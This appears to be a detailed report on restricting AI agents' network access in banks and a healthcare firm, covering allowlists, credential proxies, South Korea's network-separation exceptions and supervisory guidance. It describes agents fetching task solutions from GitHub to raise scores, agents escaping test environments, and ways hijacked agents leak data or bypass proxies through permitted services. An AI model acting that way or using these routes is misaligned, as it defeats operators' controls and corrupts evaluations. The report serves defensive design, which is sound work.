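In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). A Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

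An egress proxy cannot identify who is directing the tool that sent a request. If an attacker takes over a firm's own tool, its traffic may look normal because the tool has permitted connections and valid credentials. Network restrictions still limit the damage by confining the attacker to systems the tool could already reach, but how much this helps depends on the tool. An attacker controlling the reconciliation agent could read a day's payments and fill the ticketing system with false reports, but could not release a payment. If the agent had authority to move money, the attacker might be able to send payments using only permitted connections.

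If an agent can make payments, the bank needs to limit those payments as well as the agent's network access. It can cap the amount per transfer and per day, restrict payments to accounts that a person has already approved, and require two people to authorise anything larger. The approvals must happen in a system that the agent cannot use, or a hijacked agent could approve its own request. Requiring two approvers also gives some protection if an attacker deceives one of them.

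### Customers' agents with valid passwords

Customers' agents also log in with valid credentials. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major US banks found unauthorised third-party agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some banks had also tracked agents that telephoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions from the user.

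Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, says Wells Fargo has also blocked or restricted them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Mills's sources attributed the restrictions to their concerns about such agents. Their accounts do not show that agents got past existing blocks.

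Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed a given action. One executive told Mills that it was hard to distinguish an agent with the customer's authorisation from one that had gained access to the account on its own. But a bank can control how much a login permits. Most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. This access lets an agent see a balance but not make a payment. The customer's data can still leak if an attacker misleads the agent.

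Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for online authentication. He told Daly that banks are right to limit or end agents' access until agents have verifiable digital credentials. With these, an agent could prove who had authorised it, for what purpose and within what limits. A bank can create something similar for its own agents now, because it issues the credentials and runs the systems that check them. Customers' agents would need a standard that banks, software companies and governments all accept. Progress in the United States is likely to be slow, since the federal government has left the states to regulate digital identity.

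### What supervisors ask of banks

By mid-October 2026 banking regulators in the United States and Europe were scrutinising banks' agents, cyber security safeguards and ability to recover from serious disruption, as Ofonagoro reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026). Binding rules for agents are harder to find. According to the newsletter *The Diligence Wall* (2026), the 2026 US guidance on model risk (the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model) leaves out generative and agentic AI. The agencies promised a separate request for information about AI but had not issued it by 9 May. Banks with agents still have to follow general rules on fair lending, cyber security and outside suppliers, so a US bank would have to justify its agent's allowlist under rules written for other systems.

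The FSB has been more specific, although it cannot bind banks directly. In June it warned that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed", as The Business Times reported in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Certavixx Technologies, which also responded to the FSB's consultation, lists the draft's controls for agents, including an identifier for each agent, a ban on certain actions, points where the agent needs approval to continue, a second authorisation before money moves, audit trails and kill switches. In October The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Unlike South Korean law, none of these controls restricts the network itself.

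JPMorganChase asked the FSB not to require the same controls for every agent. It would prefer examples of good practice to fixed technical requirements, because agents differ in what they can reach and how much harm they can do. Certavixx gives the example of a bank that uses the same model to draft internal research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, and make payments. A mistake in a payment does harm sooner than a mistake in a summary.

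This argument is sound, but it relies on banks classifying their agents correctly. In its March article, JPMorganChase proposed lighter limits for confined agents that can only read, and the strictest limits for agents that process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and can act externally, which is close to Willison's dangerous combination. The reconciliation agent could fall into either group. It can only read the ledger, so a hurried assessor might call it low-risk, but it also processes text from strangers and sends customers' data to an outside model. A fixed minimum, such as default deny for every agent that reads customer data, would protect against that misjudgement. It would also add work where agents do not need the restriction, and banks have an interest in flexibility because they pay for the controls.

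In late November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation, and must also consider operational resilience. The reconciliation agent carries out none of these activities, but the version whose tickets trigger refunds would come much closer to moving money.

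The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. The paper states that it is a contribution to research and discussion, is not regulatory guidance or DFSA policy, and creates no supervisory requirements. It starts from the deployed system rather than the model, and considers what the system can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect. Under this approach, a bank would not be able to approve a model once and then use it anywhere.

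The paper also separates control over what an agent may do from control over whether it achieves the intended outcome. For instance, a bank's reconciliation agent could stay within its allowlist and still mark a fraudulent payment as matched.

The paper also warns that suppliers that seem different may rely on the same infrastructure, models or identity services. Suppose the imaginary bank keeps a second reconciliation agent from another company as its backup. If both agents call the same hosted model, an outage at the model's provider stops both. The bank would learn of this shared dependency by asking each supplier which model it uses and where that model runs. The paper also says that recovery takes more than restarting the service, and is complete only when a bank can trust its identities, systems, data and transaction records again.

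To verify these controls, a supervisor or auditor has to look at the whole task. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, told Daly that auditors usually examine individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, he said, they must also test the full sequence of actions, including unexpected paths. He recommends that a company reassess its controls when it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the prompt or widens the agent's mandate, with more effort for riskier changes. Reviewing only the allowlist can miss an important change. For example, if the imaginary bank's ticketing system started emailing tickets to suppliers, the list would still have the same three entries.

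## South Korea's network separation rule and its exceptions for AI

Article 15 of South Korea's supervisory regulation on electronic financial services requires banks, insurers, card companies and payment firms to keep their internal systems separate from the internet. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) makes the rules for the sector, and the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) inspects firms and enforces the rules.

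The rule dates from 2013, when a cyberattack disrupted computer systems at banks and broadcasters, according to Park's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026). *AI시대 금융보안 '분리'에서 '책임 있는 연결'로* (2026), an opinion article in the technology newspaper 전자신문, describes separation as the most intuitive and powerful way to protect internal systems in the years that followed. An attacker on the internet cannot directly attack a machine that has no route to the internet, whatever flaws its software has. Inspection is also fairly simple, because an inspector can look for a connection without judging how well the firm set up a filter.

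### Why a hosted model breaks the rule

The strictest part of the duty is item 5 of the article's first paragraph. It requires firms to physically separate any information system in their computer rooms, and any terminal that connects directly to those systems for security work, from the internet and other outside networks. The FSS (금융감독원) restates this requirement in its no-action letter (*비조치의견서*) on security uses of AI.

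If the imaginary bank were in Seoul and ran its reconciliation agent in the computer room, next to the ledger copy, any call from the agent to its hosted model would break the rule, even if the call contained no customer data. An allowlist with a single entry would not help, because the rule prohibits the connection regardless of what passes through it. A private link to the provider would probably break the rule too, because the rule covers outside networks in general and lists the internet only as an example.

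The bank could comply by running a model on its own hardware inside the computer room. It would then have to do without the hosted models that most firms use, including those the FSC now wants banks to test.

### Exceptions for office software

In August 2024 the FSC and the FSS published a roadmap for loosening the rule. According to *Fintech 2026* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026), separation had restricted the use of generative AI and cloud software. The roadmap let firms use both if the authorities designated the service as an "innovative financial service". This designation is part of South Korea's regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme that lets firms try things a rule would otherwise forbid and is unrelated to the sandboxes in which an agent's code runs.

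Asia Business Daily's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector* reports that the authorities preferred gradual change because firms had built their security on the assumption that outside networks could not reach their systems. By January 2026, 32 firms had permission to run 85 cloud programs under the scheme. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) cites this record as sufficient grounds for a permanent exemption.

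That exemption took effect on 20 April 2026. Firms can now use cloud software on their internal networks for administrative and back-office work without applying for approval each time. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) sets out the conditions. The Financial Security Institute, the sector's security body, screens the software beforehand. The firm has to secure the computers and phones that connect to it, check its own controls every six months and report the results to its chief information security officer. The January proposal also listed encrypting the connection and blocking unauthorised internet services.

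The exemption does not apply to personal identification information or personal credit information, so it does not cover the reconciliation agent, whose ledger entries show who paid whom and how much. Replacing customers' names with codes would not be enough, because firms still need approval under the regulatory sandbox to use pseudonymised data in cloud software. Names would also be hard to remove reliably, because payers can type them into the reference field. The FSC also said in April that it still intended to ease the rules for generative AI, which suggests that the exemption was not meant for hosted models.

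### The one-year letters for security AI

The next exception came a month later, in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Asia Business Daily's *"Defending AI with AI"...Government Loosens Network Separation for Security AI* reports that Mythos found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Korean officials feared that attackers would use such models against banks, while the separation rule kept banks from using the models to find the same flaws first.

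The Financial Services Commission (FSC) discussed its plan to ease the rules with security chiefs on 22 May and published it three days later in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). Selected firms would receive a no-action letter, a regulator's written promise not to penalise a specified practice. Each letter lasts one year and covers only defensive uses, such as searching for flaws with a hosted model or running cloud security software. Outside experts assess each applicant's security management and ability to use AI. In return, firms report to the government on the threats they find and how to defend against them.

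In September the Financial Services Commission (FSC) lowered the thresholds for a second round and opened it to electronic financial service providers, such as payment companies (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026).

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets of a financial firm | 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) | 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion) |
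| Minimum regular staff | 1,000 | 300 |
| Electronic financial service providers | Not eligible | Eligible with 2 trillion won in yearly transactions and over 10% of sales from these services |
| Eligible firms | 49 | 75 (59 financial firms and 16 providers) |
| Places | About 10 | Up to 15 |
| Firms selected | 10, in June | 13, by early November |

The first ten financial firms to receive no-action letters for security AI were the banks Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank, the securities firms KB, NH Investment and Mirae Asset, the insurers Samsung Fire and Hanwha Life, and Hyundai Card, according to 김 (2026), in *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급*.

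At a parliamentary audit on 8 October, the lawmaker Park Min-kyu said that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied. *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* (도, 2026) reports that he blamed the expense of building an AI security system and the exception's one-year term, which has no provision for renewal. Small firms also have fewer security staff, and Park put the average at a savings bank at about six.

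The FSC planned to announce the second-round winners on 7 October but postponed the decision after a series of attacks on banks. *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정* (서, 2026) reports that it had notified 13 firms by 6 November. They include NH Nonghyup Bank, Industrial Bank of Korea, Samsung Life, Kyobo Life, Shinhan Life, Toss Securities and KB Kookmin Card, along with the payment services Kakao Pay and Toss Pay. KB Kookmin Bank was again not selected and is now the only one of the five largest banks without an exception. In September, attackers had stolen the data of 2,091 customers from its mobile system for staff. Some observers linked the theft to the bank's rejection, but an industry source thought it was probably just a matter of sequence.

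The third round was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and was originally meant for all the remaining eligible firms. In September the FSC left its date and size open, and in early December there was still no public sign that it had started. The round may be unnecessary, because on 5 November the FSC announced that it would write the exception for security AI and security software into the regulation itself, according to *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026). The amendment's timing matters most to the first ten firms, whose letters expire around June 2027. If it is late and the FSS does not extend the letters, those firms would have to disconnect the systems they have just built.

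### The controls that replace separation

Suppose the imaginary bank wins a place and sets up a second agent to look for flaws in the source code of its payment software. The letter from the Financial Supervisory Service (금융감독원) allows systems in the computer room, and the terminals used for security work on them, to connect directly to approved services. Examples of these services include the AI models GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the security products Falcon, SentinelOne and Splunk. The bank keeps this exception only if it applies a list of replacement controls.

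Some controls apply to the provider, which must hold at least one of seven security certifications, such as the American FedRAMP or the Korean ISMS-P. The bank must also buy a managed business version of the model, under a contract that forbids training on the bank's data. These controls matter for a code-checking agent because it sends the bank's source code outside the bank, and anyone who obtained that code could also search it for flaws. The certifications assess how a provider runs its service, not whether the model will ignore an instruction planted in a code comment.

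The bank must also control every outside connection except those to the approved services. This includes general internet access, outside APIs (interfaces that let a program use another company's service) and third-party apps. The Korean term in the letter means "control" and could be read as allowing supervised access. The safer reading is that the bank must block these connections, because the promise of no action covers only the connections described in its application.

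In effect, the bank moves from a near air gap to an allowlist with default deny. This isolates the bank much less, although the agent still cannot send the code to an arbitrary address. The letter does not require an egress proxy, a separate zone or a sandbox, so firms can meet the same condition with barriers of very different strength. If the firewall checks only the model's address, a hijacked agent could leak the code by the route a researcher found in Claude Cowork.

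The bank also has to protect and regularly check its API keys and administrator accounts, register each user and terminal, require multi-factor authentication at login, and give each account only the privileges it needs. A credential proxy would be a good way to protect the keys, but a bank could also comply by storing them carefully on the agent's machine, where a hijacked agent might find them.

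The letter is less strict about personal data than the April exemption. It requires the bank to monitor and control whether credit information or identifiers are entered, processed or sent out, but does not exclude such data. Source code should contain little of either, though developers sometimes leave real customer records in test files. Activity logs from a cloud security tool are more likely to contain personal data.

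Finally, the bank must monitor for unusual behaviour and keep records of connections, use and administrators' actions for at least a year, which is longer than Anthropic took to discover any of its four incidents. The FSS can still penalise the bank for failing to meet the conditions, giving false or incomplete information, or doing something different from what it described. For example, a bank that applied to use an agent to check source code could lose its protection if it then let the agent attack live systems.

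The FSS issued the first letters in June, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments during hacking exercises. An agent that looks for flaws in a bank's software does similar work, and it may run much closer to important systems. The letter has no condition that specifically covers an agent attacking the approved service or other machines in the computer room. The bank could reduce this risk by giving the agent a copy of the code in a sandbox with no route to the live systems that run the code.

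### Immunity for outages

An interim review of the first round found that hosted models analysed several million to tens of millions of lines of code within hours and performed equally well for experienced and inexperienced users. Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) adds that the flaws found were unlikely to lead immediately to security incidents, because banks have other layers of defence. The review nevertheless called for faster patching.

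A bank that rushes a patch to its payment software may interrupt payments for an afternoon and be penalised for the outage. If it spends a month testing the patch first, the flaw stays open during that time, but the bank may never be penalised for the delay. Banks face this choice more often when a tool can find flaws in hours.

In May the FSC therefore proposed to reduce or waive sanctions for minor errors caused by active patching, provided the firm restored service promptly and protected its customers. On 2 July it announced that its Immunity Review Committee had approved immunity for IT outages during AI security testing and patching. It also distributed guidelines on responding to threats from advanced models, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026).

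The announced immunity for outages makes it less risky for a bank to act on what its code-checking agent finds, but it may not cover a leak of customer data during the same test. Banks may also test patches less carefully once outages have fewer consequences for them. The May proposal partly addresses this risk by limiting relief to minor errors and requiring prompt restoration, which gives banks a reason to prepare a way to undo each patch.

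### The argument over lifting the rule

The FSC wants to ease the rule for much more than security uses. It argues that separation slows both defence and the adoption of AI across the business. In July its chairman, Lee Eok-won, said that closing networks and restricting access "can no longer keep pace with evolving AI attacks", The Investor reported. In June he had told the heads of financial groups that he aimed to ease the rule fully during 2026 for firms with strong AI security, according to The Korea Times' *Chief regulator says efforts underway to ease network separation rules*. He also asked them to plan how they would use AI once the rule was gone, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies* (2026).

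Some security specialists support easing the rule. An information security official at a large bank told Asia Business Daily that easing was essential for studying AI-based attacks before they happen. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells segmentation software, argues that separation does little to contain an attacker who is already inside the network. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, because a rule about the outer boundary does not control what one internal machine can do to another.

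Others object that an outside AI service needs an opening in the network, which attackers can use. Yeom Heung-yeol, a professor of information security at Soonchunhyang University, thinks easing the rule may create new routes of attack. He wants firms to choose controls according to assessed risk and to use several layers of defence. A security expert at a commercial bank preferred to keep the existing approach, in which the authorities review each exception separately. They disagree with the FSC mainly about how fast to ease the rule and what has to be in place first, and neither argues for keeping it unchanged forever.

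The autumn attacks intensified the dispute. *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank lost the data of about 25,000 customers and Hana Bank the data of 89, while Woori Bank detected attempts but had found no leak. The attackers got in through externally connected loan and staff-support systems and did not reach the core financial network. Supporters of separation concluded that the rule had protected the most important data, and that banks should first secure neglected systems such as websites for loan brokers. A senior official replied that separation had little direct connection with the leaks and that banks would need AI to defend against more advanced attacks.

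The attacks are weak evidence for or against network separation, because the core network would have stayed safe whether separation stopped the attackers or they took the easier systems and left. They are stronger evidence against the FSC's plan to free capable firms first, since Shinhan and Hana had both passed the expert screening in June. The exception probably did not cause their leaks, since it covered only connections to security services, but the screening evidently did not ensure that a bank's less important systems were secure. *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (이, 2026) reports calls to verify that replacement controls work in practice before easing the rule further.

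The FSC has since started to address those systems. A draft amendment of 18 November would require every firm covered by the electronic finance law to find and list all its IT assets. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 staff would have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once. *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* (류, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for both changes. The inventory would also help with agents, because a bank can only restrict the connections of machines it knows it has.

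### What could come after separation

The FSC still plans to lift the rule fully, but its timetable has slipped. On 5 November it set up a task force to draft a phased plan by the first quarter of 2027. Park reports that the members come from the ministries, the intelligence service, the financial authorities and the industry. The task force will consider how to protect data according to its importance, how much responsibility chief executives and security officers should bear, and how firms should keep operating after a breach.

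It will also consider zero trust, in which systems check every request, even those from inside the firm's own network. At a conference on 12 November, Heo Se-kyung of the Financial Security Institute said that firms must stop trusting users merely because they are on the internal network. Jeon Sang-mi, a PwC consultant, advised firms to plan the necessary investment over three to five years, according to *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* (이, 2026). A firm that followed her advice would still be building its new defences well after the task force's plan is due.

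Zero trust alone would not stop the one-cent payment attack, because the hijacked agent is allowed to read the ledger entries. The bank would still need egress limits. Whether fully lifting the separation rule is safe for agents therefore depends heavily on whether the new rules keep a duty like the one in the no-action letter, under which a firm opens only the connections it has named. If the new rules leave this to each firm, a bank in a hurry might give its agents access to the whole internet, even if more careful banks keep their allowlists.

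On 1 December the FSC again said that it would widen the exceptions and exempt firms with advanced security from the rule. It also plans staged trials of agents that carry out financial transactions for consumers, with common standards for an agent's identity, delegated authority and transaction records (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질*). These standards resemble the verifiable credentials that Andrew Shikiar recommended for customers' agents in the United States, but in South Korea a single national regulator is organising the work.

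For now, voluntary guidelines in force since 22 June advise firms to use AI only as an aid under human supervision, with a person responsible for the final decision (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies*, 2026). If a Seoul bank wanted to use the reconciliation agent today, the guidelines would call for a person to supervise its matches. The bank would also need either a designation under the regulatory sandbox or a model running in its own computer room.

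## A healthcare company's allowlists for its agents

South Korea's no-action letters require a firm to open only the outside connections it has named, but each firm chooses how to enforce this. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a detailed design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. Each kind of agent has its own allowlist.

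The nine agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model run commands and install programs on a computer, send messages and rewrite its own instructions. The agents ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud and used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Judging by the destinations Maiti lists, they did software development, operations and security checks, not patient care. But an agent that could query a company database might still leak patient records, which are protected by the US health privacy law HIPAA.

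### What the audit found

On 11 March 2026 an OpenClaw agent called Tony checked the nine machines for exposed passwords, loose file permissions and inconsistent settings. Six machines had no problem above low severity. The other three had four high-severity problems between them. The first kept 12 keys and passwords in a file that loads whenever someone opens a command line, and any program on the machine could read the agent's main settings file. The second also had a settings file that any program could read, and the third had an exposed Bedrock key. The company fixed all four problems that day through automated procedures. Several medium-severity problems, involving settings and tokens left in working folders, were still open when Maiti wrote.

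Exposed keys make an allowlist less useful. If a hijacked agent finds a GitHub token and GitHub is on its list, the agent can do anything the token permits.

Tony can log in to every machine, so Maiti considers it the most valuable target in the fleet. Tony's actions go into a log that it cannot change or delete. Maiti suggests that future audits could use an ordinary scanner instead, or have one system find problems and another fix them. An ordinary scanner would probably have been enough here, since all four serious problems were visible in file contents and permissions.

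### The planned layers of defence

Maiti's design has four layers. The first is gVisor, software that sits between a container and the core of the host's operating system, making flaws in that core harder to reach. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. The other layers are a credential proxy, an allowlist for each agent, and labels and rules that mark which text the model should distrust. Maiti calls the labels and rules the most brittle layer because they work only if the model follows them.

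The abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but Maiti later calls it the "current migration target". The machines in use had much weaker controls.

| Control | Newest machine image, 9 March | Planned system |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | Filtered name lookups | An allowlist for each agent |
| Keys and passwords | A file that only its owner can read | A credential proxy |
| Isolation of the agent's code | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
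| Defence against injected instructions | Rules in the agent's instruction file | Rules, plus labels on every message |

The planned system runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and Kubernetes would enforce these lists:

| Kind of agent | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Anthropic's model service, GitHub, and the project-management tool Linear |
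| Operations | Anthropic's model service, Slack and Telegram |
| Security audit | Anthropic's model service, the fleet's own machines, and Google Cloud's metadata service |

Separate lists limit what an attacker gains from any one agent. A hijacked operations agent cannot reach the company's code on GitHub, and a hijacked development agent cannot post to Telegram. But the lists name Anthropic's own service, while the existing agents reached Claude through Amazon, so the lists would cut those agents off from their model unless the company also changed provider. The agent with the widest access is also allowed to reach the metadata service, which is risky because that service can hand out a machine's cloud credentials.

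### Credential proxies in practice

In Maiti's design, the credential proxy is a small container beside the agent's container. It adds keys to requests, checks their destination, and limits their size and number.

The design may let the agent bypass the proxy. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share one network address. A standard network policy applies to the whole pod, so it cannot allow the proxy to reach Anthropic's service while blocking the agent in the same pod. A hijacked agent could contact the service directly with an attacker's key, which is how files left Claude Cowork. The company could prevent this by running the proxy in a separate pod and allowing the agent to reach only that pod.

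Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels, has a credential proxy outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy handles most outgoing requests in one of three ways. If a request matches a rule that has a credential, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request. If no such rule matches but the destination is on the allowlist, the proxy forwards the request without a credential. It blocks everything else. An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, to one part of a site or to requests that only read data.

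Everyone in a Slack channel can ask Claude to use the credentials assigned to that channel. A credential proxy prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse, so the account behind the key still needs narrow permissions, like those banks are giving their agents. Claude Tag is unavailable to organisations that have applied Anthropic's HIPAA configuration to Claude Code and Cowork, so a healthcare company that has done this would need another product or its own proxy.

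In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter proxy they built for SplitBench, their system for testing coding agents. The proxy adds the model key and, by default, forwards only requests for the model's output, so an agent cannot store files in the provider's account or use the provider's web search. At the imaginary bank, the same restriction would stop the reconciliation agent from searching the web through its model provider, even if someone had left that tool switched on.

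### How far the evidence goes

Maiti, vice-president of trust at the healthcare technology company Commure and founder of nFactor Technologies, helped to build the system and is also assessing it. The paper reports a 90-day deployment, but the three machine images it describes date from 3 February to 9 March, a span of 34 days. The audit checked keys, permissions and settings but did not test whether a hijacked agent could send data out, so the six clean machines are not evidence that the egress limits worked.

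Maiti also compares the design with eleven cases from a two-week study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and nine in the conclusion, but lists a direct defence against only eight in the detailed comparison. Of the other three, one has a partial defence, one is the model provider's responsibility, and one was helpful behaviour that needed no defence. Maiti matched defences to the cases without rerunning the attacks.

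The paper is better evidence of what agents' network access looks like before anyone restricts it. The first machine image it describes had no firewall, and the second still allowed every outgoing connection. Larger companies have also left outgoing connections unrestricted. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products, one of which ran agents' code in a container with no outbound restrictions. The products' developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure that was safe for ordinary applications would also be safe for agents. The monitoring system raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from trusted internal services.

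### From default deny to a written policy

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a worked example of egress rules for agents on Kubernetes. The policy first denies all connections in both directions, then allows the agent to make DNS lookups and to contact a gateway and one model service. The gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, checks the content of each tool request as well as the tool's name. The agent can't reach the Kubernetes controls directly and has to make any change through the gateway.

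The model service needs a rule based on its domain name. Standard Kubernetes network policies identify outside services by IP address, but a large hosted service runs on many machines and its addresses change. If the healthcare company permits the model's current address and the service then moves, the agent can no longer reach the model, and the old address, still on the list, may now belong to another customer of the same cloud company. Permitting the cloud company's whole address range would keep the agent working, but it would also let the agent connect to any machine an attacker rents there.

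With a rule based on names, the bank lists the model service's domain name, and software such as Cilium, a networking tool for Kubernetes, keeps track of the IP addresses. When the agent looks up a permitted name, Cilium reads the answer and allows connections to the addresses in it. If the service moves to a new address, Cilium picks it up at the next lookup.

Rules that allow sites by name have weaknesses too. Many websites can share one address, so allowing it for a permitted site may also allow the others. Houlamy and colleagues' egress proxy rejects a connection if the encrypted session names a different host from the permitted one. It also rejects a permitted name that resolves to an internal address. Podala Narasimha's example allows the agent to look up any name, which would let data leak through the lookups. A bank should allow lookups only of the names the agent needs.

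Support for rules based on domain names varies between cloud companies. Podala Narasimha notes that Amazon's standard network policies for Kubernetes don't support them, so a customer has to add Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft offers them as a paid extra, and Google allows at most 50 IP addresses for each name.

The reconciliation agent's policy can be short:

```
NETWORK POLICY: reconciliation agent

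DENY    all incoming connections
DENY    all outgoing connections, except:
ALLOW     lookup of the names "gateway" and "model service"
ALLOW     encrypted web traffic to "gateway"
ALLOW     encrypted web traffic to "model service"
LOG     every connection, allowed or denied
```

The gateway connects to the ledger copy and the ticketing system, so the agent can still reach all three of its usual destinations. The bank has to enforce the policy from outside the agent's machine, because an agent that takes control of the machine could change any rules stored there. The script that tests for outside connections before each run should also confirm that permitted connections work.

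### Checking each request

This policy controls where the agent connects but not what it does there. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a proxy that also controls individual requests. The researchers built it while training a group of cooperating agents, partly on programming tasks whose solutions were already public. In one set of tasks, they removed the solutions from the project's stored history, but in 24 of 66 sessions the agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

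The researchers could not disconnect every agent from the internet, because some tasks required software packages from it. Their proxy therefore applies an ordered list of rules, each of which can specify a host (the server), a path (the part of the site) and a method (the type of request, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it). The proxy denies any request that no rule allows.

Zarov and colleagues block the package registry paths that lead to the task's own code before they allow the rest of the registry. The order matters because a permitted registry can also supply the forbidden solution. A bank could use the same method to block a ticketing system's email function while letting agents create tickets.

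To read paths and methods, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The bank installs a certificate on the agent's machine so that programs there accept the proxy as the other end of the encrypted connection. The proxy reads the request, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. Request rules for the reconciliation agent might look like this:

```
REQUEST RULES: reconciliation agent (first match applies)

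REFUSE  any request that already contains a key
ALLOW   POST to model service, path "messages"        add model key
ALLOW   GET from ledger copy, path "last night"       add read-only key
ALLOW   POST to ticketing system, path "new ticket"   add ticket key
REFUSE  everything else, and return the reason
```

If the gateway applies these rules to the model's traffic too, the bank should delete the direct route to the model from the network policy, because the agent could otherwise use that route to bypass the check.

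When Zarov and colleagues' proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns an error with the reason. This lets the agent stop or report the problem, whereas a tool that receives no answer may wait for minutes and then retry. The stated reason could also help a persistent agent look for another route, so repeated refusals should alert staff.

The proxy can also run in an audit mode, which allows every request but logs those it would otherwise refuse. This would help the bank find missing entries before it enforces the list, though a trial of a few ordinary nights could miss a connection that the agent needs only at the end of the month. Audit mode gives no protection, so the bank should run the trial with invented payments, and a person should review each logged destination before adding it to the list.

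Some runs need broader access at the start. Zarov and colleagues let a machine download its software under one policy and then switch to a stricter one before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old policy, so the agent cannot keep using them. The bank could install the agent's packages this way before any payment data arrives.

A proxy that decrypts traffic needs strong protection, since customers' payment details and the bank's keys pass through it in readable form. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself had failed. A bank would do better to configure a well-tested proxy than to write one.

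### What an allowlist cannot stop

An agent can misuse a service that its allowlist permits, as happened with Claude Cowork and with OpenAI's package server. The risk is greater on shared platforms because anyone can open an account on them. Maiti argues that an agent with an allowlist cannot send data to an arbitrary webhook, an address that accepts messages from other programs. But the operations agents may contact the Slack host that receives such messages for all of Slack's customers, so an attacker's Slack workspace would be reachable through the same permitted hostname. If the platform gives each customer a separate path, rules on paths can limit the agents to the company's own workspace. Claude Tag similarly uses a separate proxy to limit most GitHub requests to the repositories that an administrator has granted.

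General-purpose allowlists contain many such platforms. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test environment for coding agents whose allowlist has 205 entries, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Some entries cover every subdomain of a site, so the agents can reach more than 205 servers. A coding agent may need many of these entries, and some tasks fail even with a list this broad. The reconciliation agent needs almost none, so the company should not start from a default list written for programmers.

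Even a short allowlist tends to grow. Maiti lists temporary access during development among the difficulties of running allowlists. At the imaginary bank, an engineer might permit a file-sharing site for one evening to investigate a fault and forget to remove it. The next engineer might then assume that the agent needs it.

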